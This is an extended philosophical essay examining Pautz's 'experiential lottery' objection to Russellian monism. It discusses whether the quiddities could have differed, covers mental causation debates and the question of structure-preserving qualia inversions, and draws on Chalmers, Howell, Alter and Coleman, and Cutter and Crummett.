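People rely on the link between conceivability and possibility all the time. Chalmers gives the example of a mile-high unicycle. None exists, but the idea contains no contradiction, so we readily conclude that one could have existed. The link needs some refinement, because it seems conceivable that water should have turned out not to be H₂O, yet if Saul Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else. Chalmers has worked out a more elaborate principle to handle such cases. Pautz deliberately leaves the principle vague, and allows that a Russellian monist might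 have no general principle and judge case by case. He needs only the assumption that Russellian monists take the conceivability of structural zombies as good evidence that they are possible. He also repeats Chalmers's challenge to people who think possibility has little to do with conceivability: why shouldn't there be only one possible world, or thirty-seven?

Some Russellian monists could do without this link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument for the theory that doesn't mention zombies. The argument is that physical structure seems to need something underneath it, consciousness needs a place in the causal order, and a single set of properties could meet both needs. A monist who accepts this argument can stay neutral on whether zombies are possible. But she can't then use a standard argument against physicalists who agree that zombies are conceivable but deny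 that they are possible, and those physicalists have the simpler theory.

Mismatched experience is, if anything, easier to conceive than absent experience. Most people can imagine the taste of something rotten and the behaviour of someone enjoying an orange, and the orange world combines the two. Pautz considers the objection, which he tentatively attributes to Thomas Nagel, that we can tell by reflection alone that this taste must lead to withdrawal. He replies that a person might keep eating because she believes another mouthful will make the taste go away. He says we can tell by reflection, at most, that she ought to want the taste to stop, which doesn't imply anything about how her body will move.

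The example is not decisive, because her odd belief explains why she keeps eating. Someone could still maintain that the taste makes people withdraw when no such belief interferes. Defenders of the phenomenal powers view, on which experiences necessitate their effects because of how they feel, say something similar.

If Pautz is right so far, mismatch worlds are possible, and the usual Russellian appeal to our ignorance of quiddities doesn't help. A mismatch world only has to share our world's structure, and we know enough about structure to conceive of such a world. Russellian monists would have to explain why the conceivability of zombies shows something about possibility but the conceivability of mismatch does not.

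Russellian monists could also deny that anything else could have filled the roles that our quiddities fill, which *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation* says is open to them. This wouldn't necessarily require them to give up the possibility of zombies because, as Pautz mentions in a footnote, a zombie world might have our structure and no quiddities at all.

Pautz next argues that mismatch worlds differ from ours in their quiddities. Let S be the complete structural description of our world, including all our brains, and let (A, B, C, …) be the quiddities that fill the roles of mass, charge, spin and so on. According to Russellian monists, S together with (A, B, C, …) grounds our experiences. A mismatch world has the same S but different experiences. If experiences depend only on structure and quiddities, then the quiddities there must be different, say (G, H, I, …). Pautz adds that this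 is plausible because Russellian monists already think that quiddities make the difference between having experiences and having none, so one would expect quiddities to affect what the experiences are like as well. A Russellian monist could reply that suitable quiddities only make experience possible and that structure determines its character, but Pautz finds this odd.

Hardly anyone will dispute that our own experiences mostly fit. Our evidence is presumably the taste of oranges itself. Our saying that they taste good is poor evidence, because people in the orange world say so too.

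The demand for an explanation remains. Since there are infinitely many combinations of quiddities, Pautz asks why we have one of the right ones: "Why did we win the 'experiential lottery'?" A Russellian monist can answer that we just did. Pautz compares our winning in this way to a monkey happening to type a line of *Macbeth*. He objects that this answer adds to the theory's brute facts, and that the fact it leaves unexplained seems to need an explanation.

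The complaint about the number of brute facts is the weaker one. Once a Russellian monist has specified the structure and the quiddities, it follows which experiences people have, so she does not need a further brute fact to account for their harmony. Lewis, a standard physicalist, also believed in quiddities, and he had just as many brute facts about which ones fill the roles. Pautz concedes that everybody has to accept some luck, since the laws and initial conditions might have produced six brains circling each other for ever in constant pain instead of us. His point is that, on Russellian monism, the character of our experience also depends on which quiddities fill the roles. On Lewis's view, the quiddities could have been different without making anybody worse off. So the argument has to rest on the claim that the Russellian monist's brute fact about quiddities calls for an explanation.

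A Russellian monist who accepts that claim needs an explanation that doesn't make the theory much more complicated. Standard reductive physicalists have one without adding anything to their theory, because a neural state can't fail to accompany itself. Pautz notes that Russellian monists could appeal to God, but could then hardly claim that their view is as simple as physicalism.

### How many assignments there are

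A small invented example shows how quickly the number of assignments grows. Suppose physics has only two basic roles, mass and charge, and there are six candidate quiddities, A to F. Each can fill either role, but not both. Any of the six can fill the mass role, which leaves five candidates for the charge role, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 assignments. The pairs (A, B) and (B, A) count separately because A fills the mass role in the first and the charge role in the second.

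If there are, to take made-up numbers, ten roles and a hundred candidates, again with no candidate filling more than one role, then there are 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 91 possible assignments, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁹.

These are counts, not probabilities. To say that our chance of getting our assignment was one in 30, we would have to assume that all the assignments were equally likely, and nothing in the example, such as a random draw, supports this. The counts also depend on how finely we divide the candidates, since splitting A into a hundred slightly different shades of A would give a much larger number without changing anything in the world. And they don't settle how many assignments are harmonious, which could be one or all of them. If there are infinitely many candidates, as Pautz supposes, there may be infinitely many harmonious assignments and infinitely many disharmonious ones, and then counting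 won't even give us a proportion.

So the word "lottery" is a little misleading. Pautz needs harmonious assignments to be special and nothing in Russellian monism to favour them. Cutter and Crummett make a point about dualism in *Psychophysical Harmony* that helps him. They say that one might have expected consciousness to respond directly to microphysical events, so that our experiences somehow mirrored the fine detail of our brains. Such experiences would be chaotic and would give us hardly any reason for what we do. This expectation seems even more natural on Russellian monism, since its quiddities belong to the smallest parts of the brain. Without some account of how quiddities combine, we have no reason to expect them to yield the experience of a round coin when someone is reaching for a coin.

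The lottery is also harder to assess for Russellian monism than for dualism. A dualist can imagine changing a single psychophysical law to spoil the taste of oranges while leaving everything else alone. If a Russellian monist imagines a change in what fills the role of charge, the change occurs everywhere, including in rocks and in the parts of the brain that deal with taste and vision. It is an open question whether any such change would spoil only the taste of oranges.

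Pautz can answer that the orange world is conceivable, and that if conceivable worlds are possible, some arrangement of quiddities must produce it. The change might be local. In a discussion of mental causation, Pautz mentions the possibility of replacing the quiddities in one person's brain while all the structure stays the same. If different quiddities can fill the same role in different places, there are far more possibilities than the toy example allows. But Pautz doesn't need local changes. It would be enough if many wholesale changes left people with experiences, such as uniform darkness, that gave them little reason for anything they did.

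### Having experiences and having the right ones

We might be lucky to have any experiences, and also lucky that the ones we have fit our behaviour. Pautz treats these as two sorts of brute fact, but the brute-fact answer conflates them.

We can illustrate the difference by adding some invented details to the toy example. Suppose that D, E and F are what Pautz calls "boring, grey" quiddities, which never contribute to experience, and that people have experiences only if both roles are filled from among A, B and C. Then 3 × 2 = 6 assignments yield experience and the other 24 yield zombies. Suppose also that only (A, B) yields harmonious experiences, while the other five produce darkness, rotten-tasting oranges and the like. Explaining why our world has one of the six would explain why we are not zombies, but not why it has (A, B) rather than one of the other five.

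Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, makes a similar distinction for theories with psychophysical laws. He asks why physical states come with such fortunate experiences, and also why the laws fit the actual states of the universe well enough to produce any experiences at all. A law that produces pain only in a state no brain ever enters would never produce pain. Similarly, if Russellian monism is true, there could be quiddities that compose experiences only when matter is arranged in some exotic way that never occurs. People made of these quiddities would be zombies, even though the quiddities were capable of composing experiences.

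In a footnote to *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz says that on Russellian monism our not being zombies looks lucky. He can say this even though he sees nothing miraculous in our having experiences on a theory that equates them with carbon-based brain states and denies them to silicon creatures. He calls that difference harmless because, on such a theory, the silicon creatures have states that lack only the carbon and are just as valuable as our experiences and just as good a basis for knowledge. A Russellian monist can't say this about structural zombies, who have nothing to make up for the missing experience.

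The luck of having fitting experiences is nonetheless more troublesome than the luck of having experiences at all. Nobody in a zombie world could care that experience was absent, so perhaps we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves in a world that has it. This doesn't explain why pain accompanies withdrawal behavior. As Cutter and Crummett point out, people whose pleasure and pain were swapped would still be conscious observers who could find their situation strange, even if they never managed to say so.

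### The lottery on different versions of the theory

Pautz states the lottery in terms of "phenomenal" quiddities, so it applies most directly to the panpsychist version. Under a different assignment, our particles would have other simple experiences. These could combine to produce a world of darkness, or one where everything tastes of rotten flesh.

Suppose a panpsychist thinks only experiences could fill the basic roles. Then every world in which something fills those roles contains some experience. But a person would still be a zombie as a whole if the tiny experiences in her brain failed to combine. So this panpsychist still has to explain why our quiddities combine, and her view does not help explain why they combine into experiences that fit.

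On the panprotopsychist version, only a special sort of quiddity can compose an experience. Pautz has this version in mind in his 2020 footnote, where he answers Chalmers's suggestion that perhaps only consciousness could underlie the brain processes that produce our reports about it. Pautz replies that it's conceivable that ordinary quiddities, which don't compose experiences, could have filled the same roles. We would then all have been zombies who made the same reports.

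The luck of fit also arises on the panprotopsychist version, though it is harder to picture. The clearest case is Coleman's panqualityism. If an unexperienced redness helps to compose what we see when we look at tomatoes, replacing it with an unexperienced stench would presumably give us a quite unsuitable experience. With a quiddity such as Pereboom's perfect solidity, no one can say what experience it would help to compose, let alone what a replacement would do. But Chalmers requires that the facts about quiddities and structure entail the facts about experience. If other suitable quiddities have different natures, they may well entail different experiences, in which case whether our experiences fit again depends on which quiddities we happen to have.

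The argument takes slightly different forms on the reductive and primitivist versions of Russellian monism. A reductionist might say that tasting something rotten is having parts with quiddities A, B and C in a certain brain state. But in the orange world people have that taste with other quiddities and a different brain state, so the reductionist would have to identify the taste with a much more complicated property that covers a great many pairings of quiddities with structures. Pautz notes this difficulty in a footnote and asks whether it is a problem for the identification. The world of suffering rocks is the most extreme case, because it requires quiddities that yield pain when they make up a rock and nothing when they make up a brain.

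Pautz, in *How Is (Constitutive) Primitive Russellian Monism Better Than Dualism?*, replies to comments by Luke Roelofs, who favours a version of primitivist Russellian monism with very few basic laws. These laws would describe how simple experiences blend and pass to larger wholes. On this view, one could in theory derive from them and physics all the detailed links that neuroscientists find between brain activity and experience, for example that greater activity in brain region S1 goes with more intense pain. Pautz doubts that the derivation would work. He also argues that laws aren't explained just because someone could know them by reasoning alone.

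Even if Roelofs were right, the lottery would remain. From the laws on the T-shirt, we could work out what experiences each assignment yields, and so which assignments are harmonious, but not why our world has a harmonious one. Pautz says in a footnote to this reply that Russellian monists can't use the problem of luck against dualism, since their own view requires luck too.

### How Cutter and Crummett use the argument

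Pautz uses the lottery argument to show that Russellian monism has lost an advantage over dualism. Cutter and Crummett adopted it to argue that harmony is evidence for God. They set out their argument assuming that dualism is true, but they also check whether the evidence would disappear under other theories of consciousness, including Russellian monism. They quote Pautz's lottery passage and conclude that harmony needs explaining under Russellian monism too.

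They make one change to the quotation, dropping the adjective from Pautz's "micro-phenomenal quiddities" so that the passage also covers the panprotopsychist version. Their own examples separate the two kinds of luck. In one world with our structure, a different set of quiddities gives everyone "boring gray phenomenology". In another, the quiddities give people no experience at all.

Cutter and Crummett add no new defence of Pautz's steps. They say that Russellian monists commonly accept a strong link between conceivability and possibility, and that much of the theory's appeal comes from accommodating zombies and inverted experiences. Both claims are fair, but a Russellian monist can reject the argument in this form by denying the link or by holding that only our quiddities could have filled the roles.

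The Russellian monist may have more trouble with the method that Cutter and Crummett use elsewhere in the same paper. When they discuss physicalism, they ask how likely harmony was, given only what one could know before finding out which experiences go with which physical states. They don't assume that mismatch worlds are possible. The same question arises for Russellian monism whether or not other quiddities could have filled the roles. Even if our quiddities are the only possible ones, nobody could have worked out in advance that they would yield the taste of oranges rather than that of rotten flesh. A Russellian monist who says that our assignment is necessary would still have to explain why we should have expected a necessary assignment to be harmonious.

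## Whether the quiddities could have been different

The lottery argument assumes that other quiddities could have filled the roles that ours fill. Alter and Coleman call this the contingency thesis in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, and they illustrate it with negative charge. Particles with negative charge repel one another and attract particles with positive charge. Suppose a quiddity R fills this role in our world. According to the contingency thesis, a different quiddity G could have filled it instead, and electrons would have moved exactly as they do now. The thesis also allows for worlds where nothing fills the role. It can hold even if a single quiddity fills every role in our world, because a quiddity that exists nowhere in our world might have taken its place.

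Pautz defines a quiddity as a property whose role other properties could have filled, which makes the contingency thesis part of the definition. But a Russellian monist only needs intrinsic properties that fill the roles and help make up experience, so she can reject the thesis and keep her theory. She might reject it because some critics think it implies that consciousness makes no causal difference, and because rejecting it seems to block the lottery argument.

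### Howell's argument that experience does no work

In his exclusion argument, Jaegwon Kim used causal closure to argue that physical causes leave no causal role for experiences as dualists conceive them. Russellian monists hope to escape this argument by appealing to the causal role of quiddities. Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, argues that they don't escape it, because the same exclusion problem arises within the quiddity.

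Howell lets R be phenomenal redness and G phenomenal greenness, as stand-ins for whatever simple experiences particles might have. In one world, R fills the role of negative charge. In another, G fills that role and R fills the role of negative spin. R therefore feels the same in both worlds but plays different roles, while G in the second world plays the same role as R in the first but feels different. In a third world, R and G obey exactly the same laws, so two particles can behave alike but differ in feel. Howell infers that whatever makes quiddities alike in feel is distinct from whatever makes them alike in behaviour, and that only the latter causes anything. The feel is as irrelevant to what a quiddity causes as a brick's redness is to its breaking a window. Experiences made up of such quiddities would be causally idle too, unless new causal powers appeared in the brain, which would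 violate causal closure.

One might object that Barack Obama, who was president when Howell wrote, had the powers of the office even though Mitt Romney might have had them instead. Howell answers that Obama had those powers, but not in virtue of being Obama. Howell can likewise grant that R is a cause, but he denies that it is a cause because of how it feels.

William Robinson made a different objection in 2018. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that even if quiddities contribute to physical causation, the experiences they compose don't inherit that contribution. This objection would remain even if nothing but R could fill R's role. The Encyclopedia suggests replying that this is an instance of a general puzzle about how large things can cause anything when their smallest parts seem to do all the causing. If that puzzle doesn't show that bricks cause nothing,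 it shouldn't show that pains cause nothing.

That answer depends on the comparison between pains and bricks, which Pautz thinks fails on the primitivist version of Russellian monism. A pigeon trained to peck at red things can peck at a chip both because it is red and because it is scarlet. This double causation is harmless because being scarlet is a way of being red. But for the primitivist, a special law connects the brain state with the experience, and this kind of dependence is found nowhere else in nature.

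### What "could have" means

Alter and Coleman reply to Howell by distinguishing two readings of the contingency thesis. It might mean that other quiddities could have filled the roles in some possible world, whatever its laws, or that they could have done so under our actual laws of nature.

If the laws may vary, a Russellian monist can accept the thesis, but it doesn't follow that experience has no effects. Causes don't generally guarantee their effects in every possible world. Striking a match can light it even if a struck match wouldn't light under other laws. Similarly, R can help produce the effects of negative charge in our world even if G produces them in another.

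Alter and Coleman grant that Howell's conclusion is plausible if the laws must stay as they are, since the same laws would then hold whichever quiddities were present. But they say a Russellian monist should reject the thesis on this reading, because on her view the laws of nature include laws about which quiddity fills which role. If it is a law that R fills the role of negative charge, a world where G fills it breaks our laws. The brick is different because a yellow brick could also break the window under our laws. Alter and Coleman suspect that Howell's argument seems convincing only because people switch between the two readings.

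Howell thinks that a quiddity with different roles in different worlds must have some further feature in each world that suits it to its role there. Alter and Coleman reply that the laws could make the difference without any such feature. Howell has a response, which is that people posit quiddities because they think a disposition needs something to ground it. If a quiddity R can have its powers just because of a law, why couldn't an electron have its dispositions just because of a law, with no need for R? This argument weakens the case for positing quiddities, but it doesn't show that they would be idle if they existed.

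Hashemi (2024), in *A Panpsychist Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, also finds the reply inadequate. Hashemi argues that if one could change the laws about quiddities without changing how anything moves, the experiential character of the quiddities still seems to have no effect. Alter and Coleman can insist that R's character does have effects, because our laws connect that character with negative charge. But nothing about R makes it especially suitable for this role, and G would have done as well under other laws.

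Even if Alter and Coleman are right about causation, their reply doesn't help with the lottery. In Pautz's world, where oranges taste of rotten flesh, the quiddities fill their roles under that world's laws. By Alter and Coleman's reasoning, the horrible taste can therefore help to cause the second helping, even though it gives no reason to take one. Our laws may rule out such a world, but dualists say the same about their psychophysical laws. We can still ask why our laws give the role to R and not to G. Alter and Coleman acknowledge in a footnote that contingent laws of this kind may seem as arbitrary as a dualist's.

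Chan, in *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?*, accepts that quiddities may be relevant to physical causation, but argues that this doesn't explain how we know about our experiences. Chan imagines a world with our structure but with "zombie bases", quiddities that cannot compose experience, where a philosopher called Chalmers would still have written *The Conscious Mind*. Robert Nozick proposed that a belief tracks a fact only if the person would not have held it if the fact had been otherwise. Our belief that we have experiences seems to fail this test, since people with zombie bases believe the same thing. A Russellian monist could answer that worlds with other laws are too remote to count, a refinement of Nozick's test that Chan leaves aside. But this answer would also protect the beliefs of people in the orange world, including those who sincerely report that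 oranges taste delicious.

### If only our quiddities could fill the roles

A Russellian monist can avoid these difficulties by rejecting the contingency thesis, even if the laws may vary. She then needs a necessary connection between quiddities and roles, and the direction of that connection matters. She might say that R fills the role of negative charge wherever R exists. Howell thinks this kind of connection would probably answer his argument, but Alter and Coleman point out that it isn't quite enough, because it allows G to fill the role too.

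To block the lottery, she has to say that R fills the role of negative charge wherever anything does, and likewise for every other role. A mismatch world has our structure, so it has negative charge and all the other basic properties. If only our quiddities can fill those roles, it would have our quiddities too. Structure and quiddities together settle what people experience, so people there would have our experiences, and there would be no mismatch.

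Step 3 of the lottery argument, that mismatch worlds are possible, would then be false. But step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so the Russellian monist must also reject either step 1, that whatever is clearly conceivable is possible, or step 2, that mismatched experience is as clearly conceivable as absent experience.

If the Russellian monist rejects step 1, she can say that rotten-tasting oranges are conceivable but impossible. Howell objects that many physicalists say the same about zombies, and that the monist can no longer criticize them for it. Alter and Coleman largely concede the point, saying it isn't clear that Russellian monists have any special reason to believe in such necessities.

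Alter and Coleman are more hopeful about denying that the troublesome worlds are really conceivable. They develop this strategy for zombies, though one could extend it to mismatches and so reject step 2. They argue that to judge whether a zombie world is conceivable, we would need a fair understanding of all the properties involved, and we hardly understand quiddities at all. If we understood them, a zombie world might seem no more conceivable than a world with round squares. Standard physicalists who don't posit quiddities can't explain the appearance of conceivability this way.

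This relies more on our ignorance than the original answer to the zombie argument did. There, the Russellian monist accepted that structural zombies are possible, but now she has to deny that they are even conceivable. If a perfect reasoner could not conceive of our structure without experience, then experience would seem to be deducible from structure by reasoning alone, which Russellian monists find incredible in some versions of standard physicalism. Alter and Coleman can reply that the deduction would require concepts of the quiddities, which physics doesn't supply. Since nobody has these concepts, it is hard to know whether they would make the deduction possible. Alter and Coleman themselves warn that Russellian monism becomes less attractive the more it relies on what we might discover about quiddities.

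They also offer a way to keep using zombies against standard physicalists. A Russellian monist who thinks quiddities exist necessarily can still say that zombies would be possible if there were no quiddities. Standard physicalists deny this, because they think structure suffices for consciousness with or without quiddities. But for this monist, the claim is about what would be possible if something impossible were true, and intuitions about such claims are not very reliable.

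A possible compromise is that only R could fill the role of negative charge, but the role could have gone unfilled. Structural zombies would then be possible, since they could have our structure and no quiddities, but swaps would not be. This would give the Russellian monist everything she wants from the zombie argument and still block the lottery. However, she would have to explain why conceivability is a good guide to whether experience could be absent but a bad guide to whether it could be mismatched. She would also have to accept that structure can exist with nothing underlying it, which Howell regards as incoherent and which undermines a common reason for believing in quiddities.

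Hashemi prefers to say that each basic property has a physical and a mental aspect, much as one drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. We can conceive of either aspect without the other, but neither can exist alone. This would make zombies impossible while explaining why they seem conceivable. But a standard physicalist can give a very similar explanation, that we have two ways of thinking about a single brain state, so the proposal gives little reason to prefer Russellian monism.

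### Chalmers's luck problem

If a Russellian monist accepts these costs and holds that our quiddities are the only possible ones, there may seem to be no luck to explain. Chalmers's own account of the luck encourages this thought. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he asked why people say that consciousness exists and that it is irreducible. He expected computational processes in the brain to explain this, with no need to mention consciousness. In a passage that Pautz quotes, Chalmers says that it then seems "somewhat miraculous" that we are right to think we are conscious.

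Chalmers traces the luck to modal independence, meaning that the brain processes could have occurred without consciousness. One remedy he considers is that "only consciousness could realize the relevant processes", subject to certain constraints. For a Russellian monist, this would mean that only quiddities that yield experience could fill the roles in those processes. But this would not guarantee that experiences fit, because people in the orange world are conscious and have the same brain processes as we do.

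Pautz argues that modal independence isn't the source of the problem, because independence and luck can each occur without the other. His example of independence without luck is the theory that only carbon-based brain states are experiences. On this theory, the silicon creatures would have only "ersatz-experiences". Pautz compares them to the inhabitants of Twin Earth, a planet in a well-known thought experiment, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. The inhabitants have many true beliefs about their liquid, and nobody thinks we are lucky to have water instead. Likewise, the silicon creatures have reliable beliefs about their own states.

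Pautz uses emergent physicalism as an example of luck without independence. On this view, necessary laws link brain states to experiences, so no possible world has our brain states and mismatched experiences. Pautz adds that, given a suitable theory of causation, experiences can count as causes of what we do. Yet the fit between experiences and behaviour remains unexplained.

Numerous and strange laws raise a puzzle about harmony only when they also agree with an independent standard, such as what people have reason to do. Pautz makes this clear by comparing emergent physicalism with a similar view of colour, which he attributes to John Campbell. On that view, colours are irreducible properties, and necessary laws connect them with the ways surfaces reflect light. These laws are just as numerous and strange, but they raise no puzzle about harmony, because colours themselves don't give anyone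 reasons to do anything.

Someone might still feel that a necessary truth needs no explanation. A simple example from arithmetic shows why this is wrong:

> 1 + 3 = 4
> 1 + 3 + 5 = 9
> 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16

Adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square number. Each of these sums is necessary, but that doesn't explain the pattern, and a child who asks about it would not learn much from being told that the sums are necessary. She needs to see the single reason behind all of them, which is that each further odd number adds two edges and a corner to a square of dots, making the next larger square.

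A Russellian monist who holds that quiddities necessarily fill the roles they do has so far offered only the equivalent of "each sum is necessary". Even if R must fill the role of negative charge, it doesn't follow that R and the other quiddities, arranged as they are in a human brain, will produce a pleasant taste when someone reaches for another slice of orange. This applies most directly to the primitivist version, which has basic laws much like the emergent physicalist's. The reductive version has no such laws, but it still has necessary facts about which arrangements of quiddities are which experiences, and these facts show the same pattern. Necessity would help if it had the right source, for example if experiences had their effects because of how they feel, as defenders of the phenomenal powers view believe.

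### What the lottery needs

"The quiddities could have been different" might mean that they are different in some possible world, or that we can't rule out other quiddities by reasoning alone. Kripke's example of water shows that the second can be true when the first is false, since water had to be H₂O but nobody could have known that without chemistry.

Step 3 of Pautz's original argument is the claim that there are other possible worlds. A Russellian monist who holds that the assignment is necessary can therefore resist the argument. But Cutter and Crummett ask how likely harmony was beforehand, and we can ask that without assuming that any other world is possible.

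The earlier toy example shows how. It had two roles, six candidate quiddities and thirty assignments, of which six yielded experience and only (A, B) yielded harmonious experience. Suppose you learn that just one of the thirty assignments is possible, but not which one. If you had divided your confidence equally among them, you would still give (A, B) a chance of 1/30, or 1/6 once you took into account that you are conscious. Equal division is only an assumption, and real quiddities may not justify it. But however you first divided your confidence, learning only that one assignment is necessary gives you no reason to shift it towards the harmonious one.

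This form of the argument doesn't need step 1 or step 3. It needs only a weaker form of step 2, that we can't rule out mismatched experience by reasoning from what we know of our structure. Alter and Coleman's appeal to ignorance actually supports this weaker claim, because if we don't know what the quiddities are like, we can't work out in advance what experiences they will yield. According to Russellian monists, someone who did know the quiddities could work it out. But she might be able to show only case by case that each brain state must have the experience it has, like a child who checks the sums without seeing the square of dots.

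The weaker argument is harder for Russellian monists to escape, but it is also less useful to Pautz. He said in his *Dilemma* that standard physicalists avoid the luck because mismatch worlds are impossible on their view. If that is enough, it should also excuse a Russellian monist who says that only our quiddities could fill the roles. If it isn't, standard physicalists need a further answer too, since reasoning alone doesn't tell us which brain state is which taste. Pautz later considered whether the identities between brain states and experiences might be lucky in this sense. He replied that a physicalist can deny that experiences give reasons by their nature, and he didn't appeal to the necessity of identities. A Russellian monist could try to deny that experiences give reasons by their nature as well.

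## Whether different quiddities would change what experience is like

According to step 4 of the lottery argument, mismatch worlds differ from ours in their quiddities, and different assignments of quiddities yield different experiences. A Russellian monist can grant that other quiddities could have filled the basic roles but reject this step by holding that our experiences would have been the same, or much the same, whichever suitable quiddities filled those roles.

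### Quiddities as an enabling condition

Pautz considers a version of Russellian monism on which phenomenal quiddities only make experience possible. Nobody has experiences unless quiddities of this general kind fill the basic roles, but it doesn't matter which of them do. Structure determines whether a person tastes an orange or smells smoke. Similarly, a film projector needs a bulb to show anything, but the film determines what it shows, whichever working bulb is used.

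On this view, the quiddities (A, B, C, …) and (G, H, I, …) would give us the same experiences, so we could not have ended up with a bad combination of phenomenal quiddities. Structural zombies are still possible, because non-phenomenal quiddities could have filled the roles.

The mismatch worlds of step 3 are harder to accommodate. In one such world, oranges taste of rotten flesh. Phenomenal quiddities can't fill the roles there, because together with our structure they would give people our experiences. So the quiddities must be of a kind that can't compose experience. People there still have experiences, but these don't consist in anything more basic, so dualism is true in that world even though it is false in ours. Pautz calls this "variable fundamentality".

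Only a primitivist can accept that an experience could occur without quiddities. A reductionist thinks that tasting something rotten is having parts with certain quiddities in a certain arrangement, so the taste could never occur without those quiddities. A primitivist thinks the taste is a further property that quiddities ground in our world, so she can allow that it occurs in other possible worlds with nothing to ground it.

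Pautz objects that the luck remains, because we can still ask why our world is not one of the dualist mismatch worlds. This objection seems too quick, because on this view our world can't be a mismatch world if it has phenomenal quiddities. The only brute fact about quiddities is that ours are phenomenal, and the Russellian monist already needed that fact to explain why we are not zombies.

However, the luck reappears in the primitivist's grounding laws. These laws pair each brain structure with a particular experience, and the primitivist, like the emergent physicalist, can't explain why pain is paired with the structure that makes people withdraw.

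Pautz's main objection is that it would be odd for quiddities to determine whether we have experiences but not what they are like. In the pixel world, quiddities do affect the quality, since the pixel people's faces would have been blue if X had been blueness. Much of Russellian monism's appeal comes from cases like this, in which knowing the quiddity explains the quality. If any phenomenal quiddity would give us the same experiences, then someone who learned that redness rather than blueness fills the role of charge would learn nothing about what anybody experiences. Structure would have to explain why a tomato looks red rather than green, and Russellian monists usually deny that it can.

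### Changes that preserve structure

Pautz credits Chalmers with the milder suggestion that different phenomenal quiddities could have changed our experiences, but only in ways that preserve their structure. On this view, tomatoes might have looked green and lawns red, but things could not all have looked grey.

If this is right, it removes a lot of luck. Changing the phenomenal quiddities could not make people see only uniform darkness, because darkness lacks the shapes and contrasts of ordinary vision. Coins would still look round to people who curved their hands to pick them up. People's comparisons among colours would also remain true, as they do in any inversion that preserves the similarities.

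Pautz finds the restriction arbitrary and asks why, if a change of quiddities can invert the colours, it can't do anything more drastic. Chalmers gives some support to the restriction in his work on the combination problem, although he isn't discussing luck there. A quiddity that fills the role of mass presumably has to come in degrees, as mass does, so any replacement for it would share that structure. He also finds it hard to see how a purely qualitative difference among the smallest things could make a structural difference to a person's experience.

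A small change to the pixel world, giving the yellow faces black eyes, shows where this defence is weak. The pixel people's physics implies only that the eyes have one property and the rest of the face another. If blue replaces yellow, the eyes still stand out. But if a slightly darker yellow replaces black, the eyes almost disappear, though every pixel obeys the same laws. Pixel physics doesn't include how much the two qualities differ, yet this affects the visible pattern. The pixel people would still say, wrongly, that their eyes stood out sharply.

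Chalmers allows that quiddities might have "surplus structure" beyond that of the physical properties they underlie. Colours, sounds and smells have it, since some are more alike than others. So the restriction isn't arbitrary if quiddities have only the structure physics describes, but it is doubtful whether anything like the qualities of our experience could have so little structure.

### What counts as structure

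Pautz also complains that "structure" has no clear meaning in the proposal. Psychologists have one fairly exact notion of structure, that of a quality space. They ask people how similar pairs of colours look, then place the colours so that the distance between any two reflects how different they seem. A swap *s* preserves this structure if it preserves the distance *d* between every pair of qualities *x* and *y*, so that *d*(*s*(*x*), *s*(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*).

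Many colour inversions fail this test. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes the space of colours as circular but asymmetric, roughly like a lopsided cone. The most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so if the two changed places, people would describe a colour as light when it looked dark to them. Pautz points out that the proposal would then exclude spectrum inversion, the case it was meant to allow. Chalmers could require only that changes roughly preserve structure, but he would have to specify how much deviation is allowed.

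Tastes raise the opposite problem, because the test may allow too much. In 1916 the psychologist Hans Henning modelled tastes as a tetrahedron, with sweet, sour, salty and bitter at the corners. If the tetrahedron is regular, every corner is equally far from every other, so sweet and bitter can swap places without changing any of the distances. Honey would then taste bitter to someone whose tastes were swapped, but she would still truly say that it is as different from lemons as it is from salt, and she would still keep eating it. Pautz suggests this swap as a counterexample, and if different quiddities could produce it, we are lucky that ours don't.

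Other definitions of structure do no more to rule out such swaps. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) shows how to define a structure using only similarity, by asking, for any two qualities, whether everything similar to one is also similar to the other. Swapping sweet and bitter preserves this structure as long as the two are similar to the same other tastes, regardless of how pleasant each is.

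Whether swapping colours preserves the structure of experience depends on whether that structure includes operations on colours, such as rotating them, or only the distances between them. The forum post *inverting qualia with group theory* considers what happens when one both swaps colours and rotates them. If red, green and blue are all equally unlike one another, swapping red and green preserves every distance. But suppose someone imagines red turning to green, green to blue and blue to red. Her twin, who has the same brain processes but has red and green swapped, would imagine green turning to red, red to blue and blue to green, which is a rotation in the opposite direction.

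*Principal bundle geometry of qualia* goes further, proposing to characterise qualities by their relational structure rather than their intrinsic nature. On the stronger view that a quality is nothing more than its relations, a perfect inversion would change nothing. The structure-preserving view would then reduce to the view that quiddities determine only whether there is experience, not what it is like.

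### Whether pleasantness could be structure

Pautz presumes that Chalmers would want to count valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, as part of its structure. Different quiddities could then still make tomatoes look green, but they could not swap sweet with bitter or pain with pleasure. Avoiding the most disturbing mismatches would therefore no longer depend on which phenomenal quiddities we had.

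It isn't obvious that valence can be structure, though. Suppose we place feelings on a scale, with agony at −10, a mild ache at −2, indifference at 0 and delight at 10. If we reverse every sign, agony moves to 10 and the ache to 2, but they are still 8 apart, and indifference is still in the middle. The order and distances on the scale give each feeling its place relative to the others, but they don't determine which end is good.

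The claim that the good end is simply the one people pursue is a version of the view that pain is bad only because of its causal relations to behaviour, and it has the same trouble explaining why the agony of a bodiless mind would be bad. It also doesn't depend on quiddities, so standard physicalists can adopt it just as easily.

If we identify the good end of the valence scale by how the feelings feel, we can still say that pain is bad in itself. But then the only apparent reason to count valence as structure is to keep quiddities from altering it. The Russellian monist would be stipulating that no change of quiddities disturbs the fit between pleasure and pursuit, which is part of what she needed to explain.

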